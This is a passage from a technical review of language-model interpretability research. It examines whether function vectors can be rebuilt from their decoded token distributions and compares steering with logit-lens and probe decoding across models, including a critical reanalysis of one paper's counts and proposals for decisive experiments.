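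Capitals are the only task in which using 100 words gave a better vector than using the full distribution (58.1% against 29.0%). The 100 words can't hold more information than the full distribution, which includes them, so the difference must come from the targets and the optimisation. Chance may also play a part, since both results vary widely and their ranges overlap. But if the ± figures are standard deviations over five random seeds, as in the paper's other experiments, the gap is about 2.7 standard errors, which is rather large for chance.

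Another possible explanation is that the restricted target turns a mild preference for city names into an overwhelming one. The original vector already promotes cities, and the query supplies the country, so a stronger push towards cities may be most of what the model needs to produce the right capital. The full target keeps the preference mild, so small errors elsewhere in the vector could outweigh it. If this is right, capitals are the task that best fits the answer-set view.

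### The same test on steps in reasoning

Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *AlgoTrace*, repeated the 100-word reconstruction in a newer model, Microsoft's Phi-4. Their vectors represent steps in reasoning instead of word tasks. The model had to plan a short round trip through several cities, and each vector averages the output of 35 attention heads over one kind of step, such as computing a distance. They then measured how injection changed the model's behaviour:

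| Step | Measure | Original vector | From top 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the nearest city | Share of paths that follow this rule | +56.1% | +21.1% |
| Propose a new path | Number of different paths | +143.9% | +62.0% |
| Compute a distance | Position of the first computation | −86.5% | −71.9% |
| Give the final answer | Position of the answer | −81.5% | −16.2% |
| Verify | Number of words about verifying | +706.5% | +71.7% |
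| Compare | Number of words about comparing | +1,103.7% | +2,458.5% |

A negative number in the third and fourth rows means the step came earlier. All six rebuilt vectors had some effect in the right direction, unlike most of the 100-word vectors in GPT-J, but five were weaker than the originals.

The exception is comparing, where the rebuilt vector was more than twice as effective. The measure counts words, but a separate control suggests that the vector does more than directly make those words more likely. Lippl and colleagues injected the original vectors just before the unembedding, where they can only boost words directly, and subtracted the largest effect they could get this way. That reduced the comparison vector's effect only from +1,103.7% to +1,059.8%. If the rebuilt vector works the same way, its 100 words contain enough information for later layers to start comparing.

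### Decoding as a system of equations

Some algebra explains why 100 words were too few for most tasks and why the whole vocabulary should have been enough. Let $z$ be the vector after the final normalisation and $u_y$ the unembedding vector of token $y$. Leaving aside fixed biases, which anyone with the model can subtract, the probability of $y$ is proportional to $e^{u_y \cdot z}$. For any two tokens $a$ and $b$,

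$$\log \frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = (u_a - u_b) \cdot z$$

This is a linear equation in the 4,096 unknown coordinates of $z$. A hundred words give at most 99 independent equations, because the ratio of $a$ to $c$ follows from the ratios of $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$. These equations fix at most 99 dimensions and leave at least 3,997 free. Requiring all other words to be improbable adds only inequalities, which exclude many vectors without singling one out. A vast number of vectors can therefore decode to nearly the same 100 words with nearly the same probabilities, and the optimisation does not favour the one that performs the task. For French, the optimiser matched the top 100 words almost perfectly but still produced a useless vector.

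If a function vector were spread evenly over all 4096 dimensions, the part that 99 equations determine would have a cosine similarity of only $\sqrt{99/4096} \approx 0.16$ with the whole vector. The top words rank highly because their unembeddings align with the vector, so the true similarity is probably higher.

The full vocabulary gives about 50,000 equations for the 4,096 unknowns. The equations are consistent because they all come from the same vector, and they determine $z$ unless the unembedding maps some direction to zero. In principle, ordinary least squares on the log probabilities would find $z$ without an optimiser.

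The equations cannot recover anything that the normalisation has removed. GPT-J's normalisation subtracts the average of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, so $v$ and $2v$ decode to the same distribution. The full distribution determines the vector's direction but not its length. A rebuilt vector with exactly the right direction could therefore still fail when injected, because a vector that is too short has little effect and one that is too long can swamp the hidden state.

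Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, express the general relation between vector and distribution through the average unembedding, weighted by probability:

$$\phi(z) = \sum_y p(y)\,u_y$$

If the unembedding preserves every direction of $z$, each $z$ gives a different $\phi(z)$, so $z$ can be recovered from $\phi(z)$. Park and colleagues treat $z$ and $\phi(z)$ as different parameterisations of the same distribution.

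This makes sense of the French result. The French vector decodes to stray characters and fragments, yet the vector rebuilt from all 50,000 probabilities scores 42.0%, against 44.7% for the original. The ratios between the probabilities act as coordinates for the vector, so it can be rebuilt from them whether or not the words mean anything.

A successful rebuild from the whole vocabulary is therefore no evidence that the vector encodes the possible answers. A failed one doesn't show that the vector contains anything the distribution lacks, apart from its length and any direction that the unembedding ignores. A test that could decide between the views would need more than 100 words but fewer than the whole vocabulary.

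### Why a close match can still give the wrong vector

The rebuilt vector for capitals scored only 29%, although the full distribution should fix its direction. One possible reason is that the vector had the wrong length. Another is that the optimiser matched the distribution only approximately, which can leave large errors in the vector even when the KL divergence is small.

For small changes $\delta_y$ in the logits, the divergence is about half their variance, with each token weighted by its probability:

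$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y p(y)\,(\delta_y - \bar\delta)^2, \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_y p(y)\,\delta_y$$

An error on an improbable token hardly affects the divergence, but such a token can be as useful as a probable one for solving the equations. By this formula, the remaining divergences of 0.0019 to 0.0145 in the full-vocabulary column correspond to typical errors of 0.06 to 0.17 in the log probabilities of the tokens that hold most of the probability. Errors on the other tokens could be much larger.

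A small example shows how far apart two vectors with similar decodings can be. Take a vocabulary of three words with unembeddings $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.01)$, and leave normalisation out. Compare the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$:

| | Word A | Word B | Word C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits from $(1, 0)$ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
| Logits from $(1, 5)$ | 1 | −1 | 0.05 |
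| Probabilities | 0.657 | 0.089 | 0.254 |

The KL divergence is about 0.0002, roughly an eighth of the smallest value for GPT-J's full-vocabulary vectors, but the cosine similarity of the two vectors is only $1/\sqrt{26} \approx 0.20$.

Exact probabilities would still distinguish them, because the second coordinate is

$$z_2 = 100\left[\log p(C) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\log p(A) + \log p(B)\big)\right]$$

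which is 0 for one vector and 5 for the other. But the factor of 100 also magnifies every error. If the log probability of word C is off by 0.01, the coordinate is off by 1. At a divergence of 0.0145, the value for plurals, the second coordinate could be off by about 38.

Normalisation would separate this pair, since $(1, 5)$ is longer and would shrink more, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the vectors $(1, 5)$ and $(1, -5)$ have the same length and rescaling affects them equally. Their divergence is about 0.0009 before rescaling, even though they point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.92.

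The results in GPT-J fit this account. Of the six tasks, capitals had the closest match over the full vocabulary but one of the worst rebuilt vectors. For antonyms, the KL divergence was seven times as large, yet the rebuilt vector kept 82% of the original's accuracy. A low KL divergence therefore does not reliably show that the optimiser has found the right vector.

### From one vector to whole models

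Mathematicians have studied the same problem for entire models. Let $f(x)$ be a model's final hidden state for a text $x$, and $g(y)$ its unembedding of token $y$. Suppose a second model, with $f'$ and $g'$, gives exactly the same next-token distribution for every text. Taking log ratios against some fixed token $y_0$ gives

$$f(x) \cdot \big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big) = f'(x) \cdot \big(g'(y) - g'(y_0)\big)$$

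Now choose as many tokens as the hidden state has dimensions, and put their differences $g(y) - g(y_0)$ into the columns of a matrix $L$, and those of the second model into $L'$. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, and if $L$ is invertible,

$$f(x) = A f'(x), \qquad A = L^{-\top} L'^{\top}$$

If two models have identical outputs, their final hidden states are the same up to an invertible linear map $A$, which is the same for every text. This result is called linear identifiability. An observer who knows the model's unembedding can recover the final hidden state itself, as in the equations for $z$.

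The theorem requires that the hidden states and the differences between unembeddings both span the whole space. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) prove a version in *All or None* that drops this condition and also covers models with hidden states of different sizes. In this version, only the parts of the hidden states and unembeddings that affect their dot products have to correspond between models with the same outputs. Anything outside those parts can differ without changing the probabilities. They also show that, under suitable conditions, certain linear patterns appear either in all models with the same outputs or in none of them. One pattern that motivated the work is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

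These results require identical distributions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that a small KL divergence is not enough. They start from a model in which each hidden state lies closest to the unembedding vector of its most probable token. To build a second model, they shuffle the unembedding vectors among the tokens and move each hidden state so that it keeps the same angle to its own token's vector. They then lengthen all the unembedding vectors in both models, which makes both models more certain of the same answers and shrinks the divergence between them towards zero. This last step leaves the hidden states unchanged, and for a suitable shuffle no linear map turns one model's states into the other's.

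For example, one model might place texts that end in "Paris" beside texts that end in "London", while the other places them beside texts that end in "banana". The difference shows up only in how the models rank wrong answers, and once both are nearly certain of "Paris", those answers get so little probability that their ranking barely affects the outputs. Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers trained on the same small pictures, which performed about equally well but sometimes had very different representations.

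In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, show that a different measure does provide a guarantee. Let $d$ be the distance between two models' logits, after subtracting each model's average logit, with $d^2$ averaged over inputs. If $d$ is small enough, the hidden states must be close to linearly related. They also prove that

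$$2\,\mathrm{KL} \;\le\; d^2 \;\le\; \frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where the upper bound assumes that every token has a probability of at least $\tau$ in both models. With a vocabulary of 50,000, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is more than 23 million. In practice it is far larger, and the guarantee is worthless. When they trained small image models to imitate a larger one, matching its logits preserved the structure of its representations better than minimising the KL divergence did. That is a good reason to rebuild function vectors by matching logits too.

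These theorems concern the last hidden state before the softmax. The algebra applies to a function vector only because a researcher sends it directly to the unembedding, which the model never does. A model's ordinary outputs may reveal much less about its middle layers, since models can behave identically and still differ internally.

### Directions that the unembedding barely reads

In the three-word example, the trouble came from a direction with almost no influence on the logits. Real unembeddings have such directions as well. The standard way to find them is the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular input directions, each with a singular value $\sigma_i$ that measures how strongly the matrix amplifies it. If the logits are off by $\delta$, the error in the recovered vector can be as large as

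$$\|\hat z - z\| \le \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

so a very small singular value allows a very large error.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examined a version of GPT-2 whose hidden states have 768 dimensions. The singular values of its unembedding fall close to zero at around the 755th, so about a dozen directions in the hidden state have almost no direct effect on the logits. Certain neurons write almost exclusively to these directions. They lengthen the hidden state, and the final normalisation then scales everything else down, which makes the model less certain. Decoding a vector can therefore show roughly how much of it lies in these directions, but little about what it contains there.

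*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) calls the weakest 5% of directions "dark". It found attention heads and feed-forward components in Llama 2 13B that are set up to write to these directions. A function vector is a sum of attention-head outputs, so part of it could lie in dark directions too.

In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) tested whether later layers of two recent models use this dark content. They gave each model 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again. Models normally copy the second half almost perfectly. The researchers then swapped the dark components of the hidden states between sequences, at the same positions and in four consecutive layers. In Qwen3-8B, this cut copying accuracy by up to 95%. As a control, they swapped enough components in directions with middling singular values to damage ordinary text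 prediction as much as the dark swap did, and copying remained largely intact. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed a milder version of the same pattern.

They also gave the models passages that contradict well-known facts and checked whether the models preferred the answer in the passage. Qwen3-8B did so 88% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the dark components among the tokens of each text in layers 20 to 23, the rate fell to 22%, compared with 81% for the control. Answers to factual questions without a passage hardly changed. In the Llama model, the preference for the passage fell only from 83% to 65%.

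The dark directions thus seem to help models use information from the prompt, and in-context learning depends on it. But Kuleshova and colleagues did not study function vectors, and copying a token is simpler than inferring a task, so function vectors may still have only a small component in these directions.

It is also risky to assume that a direction with a small singular value has little effect on the output. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) took the part of the final hidden state that lies in the weakest 5% of directions and replaced it with its average over many texts. In ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, this moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but the KL divergence it caused was, on average, several times as large.

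This happens because the leading candidates for the next token often differ along these weak directions. For example, "cup" and "glass" may both be likely after "She poured the milk into the". A weak direction has a small singular value because most of the vocabulary varies little along it, but a slight shift in that direction can still change which of the two words is more likely. The effect depends on how concentrated the prediction is. When Xu flattened the distributions by raising the softmax temperature, the effect shrank and then reversed.

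The directions that the KL divergence constrains least therefore depend on the vector being reconstructed. If the vector decodes to a few dominant words, matching the distribution recovers the directions that separate those words, even weak ones. If it decodes to a flat distribution, the reconstruction is most likely to get the weakest directions wrong.

### What a decisive rerun would look like

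An experiment that could settle more would split the original vector instead of asking an optimiser to guess the missing part. Choose a set of words $S$, fold the normalisation's learned weights into the unembedding, and let $P_S$ project onto the space that the differences $u_a - u_b$ between those words span. Then

$$z = P_S z + (I - P_S)z$$

The relative probabilities of the words in $S$ depend only on $P_S z$, not on the remainder. Researchers could convert each part back to the scale of the original hidden state and inject it separately. If $S$ were the set of possible answers to a task, this would test the answer-set view directly, without requiring all other words to have zero probability. Equally large sets of random words would serve as controls. These controls are essential for tasks with many answers, because 2,398 words could span more than half of a 4,096-dimensional space, and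 almost any set of that size would capture much of the vector.

Tasks with few answers would be more revealing. The "next day" and "previous day" tasks both have the seven days of the week as answers, and the differences between those days span at most six dimensions. A researcher could combine the part of the "next" vector that lies in those dimensions with the rest of the "previous" vector, then inject the result after "Monday". If the model outputs "Sunday", the rest of the vector determines the task. If it outputs "Tuesday", the information is in the six dimensions, but GPT-J also outputs "Tuesday" without an injected vector, so the researcher would need to test the opposite combination too. Swapping the dark 5% of each vector in the same way would show whether that part matters.

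The rerun should include several current open-weight models, since function vectors decode unusually clearly in GPT-J. It should begin by testing the method on the full set of log probabilities, solving for the vector at high numerical precision, restoring its original length, and injecting it. The rebuilt vector should reproduce the original vector's accuracy almost exactly. If it doesn't, the likely causes are rounding errors or directions that the unembedding ignores, and the later results would be hard to trust.

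Finally, the rerun should measure errors at the injection layer, because later layers still have to process the vector. *FishBack* (2026) provides a suitable measure. Let $H$ be the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's output probabilities, and $J$ the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change at the injection layer alters the final representation. For a small error $\epsilon$ in the injected vector,

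$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^\top J^\top H J\,\epsilon$$

Direct decoding in effect leaves out $J$, so it can underweight an error that later layers would amplify, or penalise one that would not affect the output. A simpler check is to decode through a lens that corrects for differences between layers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses a lens that only rescales and shifts each coordinate, so that it cannot learn the task. The approximation with $J$ holds only for small errors. If a rebuilt vector is far from the original, researchers would have to inject both vectors on many queries and compare the model's full output distributions.

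## Whether what can be read from hidden states matches what can be caused by changing them

If a task representation mainly encodes the possible answers, then a vector that makes a model perform a task should decode to those answers. Function vectors from GPT-J often do. Researchers can test how far this holds by comparing what vectors decode to with what injecting them makes a model do, across many tasks and models.

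### Twelve tasks in six models

*Steerable but Not Decodable*, by Mohammed Nadaf, compares what can be read from hidden states with what can be caused by changing them. It uses the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The twelve tasks include antonyms, capitals, plurals, translation into Spanish, the usual colour of an object and the first letter of a word. Each task has eight templates, such as "The capital of France is" and "capital(France) =".

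For each template and layer, Nadaf averaged the last token's hidden state over 15 prompts with five demonstrations each, then subtracted the average for the same 15 queries without demonstrations:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{with}}] - \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{without}}]$$

The paper calls $v$ a function vector, but it contains every difference between the two kinds of prompt, while Todd and colleagues' vectors contain only the output of a few selected heads.

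Nadaf added each vector to prompts without demonstrations, trying many layers and strengths and keeping the best result. Steering counted as a success if accuracy exceeded 10%. For decoding, Nadaf ran the same kind of prompt without the vector, applied the logit lens at each layer, and checked whether the first token of the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. Decoding counted as a success if this happened for more than 10% of queries at any layer. The 72 combinations of task and model came out as follows:

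| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Decoding fails | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf found more cases where steering works but the lens does not reveal the answer than cases where the lens reveals it but steering fails. Nadaf had expected to find the second kind. In the base version of Llama, steering with the vector for capitals gave 88.0% accuracy with the best template, but the lens found the right capital for at most 5.6% of queries at any layer.

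The vectors themselves were also hard to read. The vectors for past tenses, plurals and Spanish exceeded 90% accuracy in several models, yet they decoded to fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". On average, 0.3 to 3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct answers, depending on the model. Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than answers. The first-letter task was a partial exception. In Llama's base version, about 82% of its top tokens were single characters, though not the right ones.

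These percentages are low, but the vectors still favour answers slightly. With about 90 answers per task and vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, random tokens would be correct only about 0.03 to 0.3% of the time. The method also counts only exact answers from the dataset, so for a past-tense vector, other past-tense verbs count as wrong.

Results for other vectors are also mixed. *Weight Patching* (2026) decoded task vectors for instruction following in three Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and found only limited meaning in the resulting words. But in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), steering vectors from models fine-tuned to behave safely or riskily often decoded to related words, such as words for caution in several languages. Those vectors came from layers 20 to 29, where the logit lens tends to work better, and vectors for the paper's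 other tasks were still unreadable.

### Stronger decoders

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* introduces the tuned lens, which corrects for differences in how layers store information. Each layer gets a translator, $A_\ell h + b_\ell$, which multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $A_\ell$ and adds an offset $b_\ell$. The translator is trained to bring the decoded prediction close to the model's final one. In one example from GPT-Neo, the tuned lens produced interpretable predictions before layer 21, but the logit lens did not.

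Nadaf used a more limited translator that can only rescale and shift each coordinate:

$$T_\ell(h) = (1 + \delta_\ell) \odot h + b_\ell$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. Training brings $T_\ell(h)$ as close as possible to the final hidden state. With this lens, 13 of the 14 gaps between steering and decoding remained. The exception was the first-letter task in the instruction-tuned Llama, where the reading rose from 4.7% to 12.8%.

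A failure is less convincing with such a limited lens, because a translator that cannot mix coordinates will miss answers that a full matrix might find. Nadaf argues the opposite, that the limitation makes a failure more convincing. Even a perfect tuned lens predicts the model's final output, so it should not show the capital if the model without the vector is not about to name it.

The third decoder is a probe with two layers and 1,024 hidden units, which Nadaf trained to predict the answer from the hidden state. A high score has to be compared with the score of the same kind of probe on random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced this control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* and called the difference between the two scores the probe's selectivity. For part-of-speech tagging, the control gives each word a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always count as a verb.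 They found that linear probes were more selective on part-of-speech tagging than multilayer probes of similar accuracy.

For the control, Nadaf shuffled the answers among the queries. To count as decodable, a task had to reach 10% accuracy with a selectivity of at least 5 percentage points. Object colours show most clearly why the second condition matters. The probe placed the right colour in its top ten for 82 to 88% of test queries, but the control scored 88 to 99%. The dataset has only about eight colours, so a probe that ignores the object and always lists the common colours does very well.

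By this rule, the probe found the answer in five of the ten cases where steering worked and the logit lens failed. The clearest was the first-letter task in Gemma's instruction-tuned version, where the lens scored 8.1%, the probe 91.2% and the control 34.6%. Nadaf describes the other five as invisible to every decoder, but three of them are object colours. For these, shuffling shows that the probe's high score is not evidence of colour information, but the information may still be there. With eight colours and ten guesses, even a probe that always identified the right colour could hardly beat the control. In Gemma's base version, the probe had negative selectivity even though the logit lens found the colour for 73% of queries.

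The probe is a poor detector for other tasks too. Nadaf tested it on queries that were not in its training data, which prevents memorisation. But if "Warsaw" was never an answer in training, the probe had little chance to learn when to output it. In Gemma's base version, the probe found none of the capitals, past tenses or plurals, while the logit lens found 93%, 67% and 80%. The probe's failures are therefore weak evidence about what the hidden states contain.

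Control tasks also have limits. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for learning random labels. A hidden state that clearly identifies each word may make any fixed labelling easier to learn.

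A control is more informative when it targets a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether patching in a state from a chain of reasoning would lead to the right answer. Because earlier states succeed more often, a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. For object colours, a similar approach would compare objects of different colours two at a time, so that the list of colours alone would not help the probe.

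### Readings after steering

Nadaf also applied the logit lens to steered runs. In Mistral's instruction-tuned version, the vector for object colours raised the logit-lens reading from 1.2% to 91.8%. In Llama's base version, the highest reading after steering was 3.5% for first letters and 7.8% for capitals. Gemma also showed little change on tasks where steering worked but decoding failed. Nadaf suggests that Mistral's vectors write answers in a form that the unembedding can read, while those in Llama and Gemma redirect attention or change what the feed-forward layers compute.

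A hidden route through the middle layers cannot explain the mismatch, because every route ends at the last layer, where the logit lens computes the model's own next-token prediction. If steering made Llama begin its response with the right capital 88% of the time, the last-layer reading would have to be at least 88%. The maximum was 7.8%, so either most of the right capitals came after the first token, the lens looked for the wrong token, or the two measurements used different settings.

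The difference between model families could have the same causes. Tokenisers differ in how they treat the space before a word, so looking up the wrong version of a token might affect Llama more than Mistral. Mistral's pattern is not uniform either, since its reading for capitals rose by only 7.8 points. In all six models, tasks with larger changes in the reading tended to have higher steering accuracy, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.88. The readings in Llama and Gemma are therefore not generally resistant to change.

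In another test, Nadaf patched hidden states between runs steered with vectors from different templates. At some layer, patching fully restored the right answers for first letters and past tenses in five of six models, and for plurals and antonyms in three. It restored nothing for reversing words or sentiment, tasks where steering also rarely works. Nadaf takes this to confirm causally which tasks are hard. But patching never recovered more than 20% for Spanish translation, one of the easiest tasks to steer. The test shows where the effects of two templates' vectors differ, which is little evidence of whether either vector contains answers.

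### How much of the gap comes from the measurements

Steering counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while decoding requires the answer's first token. A response that begins "the city of Paris" would count for steering but could fail the decoding test. The mismatch is worst for the first-letter task. A single letter can appear by accident in an unrelated word, which inflates the steering score. The decoding test also requires "A" without a leading space, although a model continuing "The first letter of apple is" would normally produce the space. This task has the largest gap in the paper, with 96.0% for steering and 4.7% for decoding.

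The choice of runs matters even more. Nadaf took the main decoding scores from runs without the vector, so they partly measure whether the model would have given the answer anyway. In seven of the ten cases where steering worked but decoding failed, the model's accuracy without steering was below 10%. The other three all involved first letters. For capitals in Llama's base version, steering raised accuracy by 80 points, from 8% to 88%, and the reported gap between steering and decoding is 82 points. One would expect a gap of almost that size just from comparing a steered model with an unsteered one, whatever the vector contains.

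Every template also names its task, usually in plain words. Llama's base version scores 84% on capitals after five demonstrations, so it can produce most of them, and "The capital of France is" already specifies the task. The vector may mainly make the model answer immediately in one word. If so, there is no reason to expect it to decode to capitals. That would also explain why vectors work almost as well in templates other than their own. Todd and colleagues' antonym vector made GPT-J give antonyms even in a sentence written to elicit synonyms, so a function vector can convey the task itself, but Nadaf's prompts don't test for this.

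The counts are less secure than the table suggests. The paper defines successful steering by the average over templates, but its table appears to use the best template. For instance, it lists naming an object's category in Llama's base version as a success, although the average accuracy was only 8.5%. Applying the stated rule to the paper's own figures gives a different balance:

| | As published | By the stated rule |
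|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 58 | 53 |
| Only steering succeeds | 10 | 9 |
| Only decoding succeeds | 3 | 8 |
| Both fail | 1 | 2 |

The two kinds of mismatch are now almost equally common. Three of the eight cases in the third row come from the sentiment task, where decoding only has to distinguish positive from negative and guessing would be right about half the time. The different treatment of this task may also explain why Nadaf counts 10 cases of steering without decoding in one place and 14 in another.

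Nadaf reports that steering is at least as accurate as decoding for every task and model, but in the paper's detailed results decoding is more accurate in 12 of the 72 combinations of task and model, even when steering uses its best template. Six of the 12 involve the sentiment task. The others include Spanish translation in Mistral's base version, where decoding is 100% accurate and steering 92%.

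The ten cases therefore give little support to the idea of a hidden route. The unreadable vectors are better evidence against the answer-set view, because they do not depend on how anyone scored the model's responses. But they work best in early layers, where the logit lens is least reliable, and they also contain every other change that five demonstrations cause.

### Interventions that create their own route

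Even a fair comparison could show a gap for another reason: an intervention may work through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. If $v$ has length one, copying that part from run $A$ into run $B$ gives

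$$h' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. The first value does not affect the output, and the second would but is always zero. Patching from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output from 1 to 5. The patch gives exactly the output for $x = 5$ without changing the third value, which normally determines the output.

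They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that mention Mary and John and then break off as John gives something to the other person. The model should answer "Mary". They trained a direction to make it choose the other name, and measured how far patching reduced the model's preference for the right one:

| Patched part | Inside a feed-forward layer | Whole hidden state after that layer |
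|---|---|---|
| All of it | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the feed-forward layer had a large effect, although patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the direction's effect depended on a part that does not reach the rest of the model. Removing the corresponding part in the hidden state made little difference. Makelov and colleagues argue that hidden states are safer to patch because all information at that position has to pass through them.

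Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the same test would reject the toy network's genuine route. When they remove the disconnected part of the direction $(0, 0, 1)$, patching gives 1.8 instead of 5, but only because the remaining vector is shorter than 1. Rescaling restores the output to 5 for both this direction and the misleading one, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in such a small network.

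Their objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger, because patching the feed-forward direction changed the predicted name only 4.2% of the time. But on factual questions, Makelov and colleagues found directions that did change the answer, for example making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole layer.

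*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole state, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained in the usual way, which rewards ever larger effects, changed the judgement of film reviews three times as much as replacing the entire input did. Training the direction to match the input's total effect removed most of the excess.

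Nadaf cites Makelov and colleagues in support of steering without decoding, but their result supports only the narrower claim that a successful intervention may not show where the model normally stores the information. Function vectors are added to the hidden state, where interventions are less likely to mislead in this way. But Nadaf tried strengths of up to five times the natural difference and kept whichever worked best on the test prompts. Copying the whole hidden state from a prompt with demonstrations, as Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend for learned directions, would show how much effect the natural state has.

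### Features that detect and features that cause

The difference between reading and causing also appears in smaller components of the hidden state. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from thousands. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, decoded each feature with the logit lens and kept the top 20 tokens. They also took the words that activate the feature most strongly, and its input score is the share of those words that are among the 20 tokens.

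The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model more likely to produce its decoded tokens. After the neutral prompt "In my experience,", take the decoded token that ranks highest in the model's prediction. If it has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, the score is the rise in

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

when the researchers amplify the feature. One layer-8 feature in their examples responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A layer-22 feature that decodes to "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and it led the model to write fluently about a girl's hair.

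Arad and colleagues tested 100 features per layer in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. High input scores were typical in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third. Few features had both. Choosing features with high output scores raised steering scores on an existing benchmark from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Their abstract reports a two- to threefold improvement, measured against lower baseline scores from an earlier paper.

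Nadaf treats this as another example of steering without decoding, but a feature gets a high output score only if it promotes its decoded tokens, so the features that steer well by this measure are readable. A feature that changed behaviour but decoded to nonsense would score low on both measures. Features in the middle layers do tend to score low on both, so some of them might do what function vectors seem to do, but these scores cannot identify them.

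Whether a direction that predicts a variable can also be used to change it depends partly on how researchers found the direction. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), probes fitted by ordinary least squares could predict a variable, but intervening along their directions did not have the expected effect. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights, gave directions close to those trained for their causal effect. Similarly, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most correlated with a behaviour were not the best set for steering it.

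### What would settle the matter

A better experiment would decode and steer in the same run. The prompt should not name the task, so "Monday →" is better than "The day before Monday is". Wang and colleagues inject vectors into uninformative prompts and score each vector by the next-token probability of the right answer. Using the first token for both measurements, with and without a leading space, would remove most of the problems above. Researchers should also choose the layer and steering strength on queries separate from the test queries.

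With these changes, steering and decoding have to agree at the last layer, so the interesting result would be how the answer develops in the layers before it. At every layer after the injection, researchers could record how much the vector raises the logits of the right answer, the other possible answers, and similar words that are not possible answers. If the vector encodes the set of possible answers, all their logits should rise together soon after the injection. If it triggers a later procedure, the right answer's logit should rise above the others only after that procedure has run, perhaps without the others rising first.

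The experiment would also need a decoder trained at the injection layer, because the logit lens is unreliable in early layers. The decoder's training data should include every possible answer but leave out some queries. Researchers would first test the decoder on states known to contain answers, to show that it can detect them.

The decisive test would be to remove whatever that decoder can read. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an earlier version by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the directions that a probe used and measured the change in the model's performance. Researchers would split the function vector as in the proposed rerun of the reconstruction test, but along the directions that the new decoder reads instead of the answers' unembeddings. If the model failed at the task without those directions, while equally large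 random deletions did little harm, the readable answers would be part of what makes the vector work. Repeating the deletion in the hidden states of prompts with real demonstrations would then show whether the model depends on the same information without steering.

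## What small transformers trained on known tasks store

A researcher who decodes or deletes part of a vector in Llama has to guess what the model treats as the task. "Give the capital" might be one task for the model, or a special case of "give a fact about this country". Small transformers trained from scratch remove this uncertainty, because the researcher writes the tasks and generates all the training data. The researcher can then ask whether an internal vector holds the identity of the task, statistics of the examples, or the outputs.

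### Markov chains as tasks

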